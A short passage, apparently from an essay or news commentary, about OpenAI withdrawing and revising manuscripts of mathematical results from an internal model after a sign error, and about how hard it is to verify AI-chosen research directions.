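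OpenAI ran into a small version of this problem in October 2026. It published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can find a sign error by reading, and a computer can check a formal proof. Neither method works for a new research direction, where it may take months of experiments to learn whether an agent chose well.
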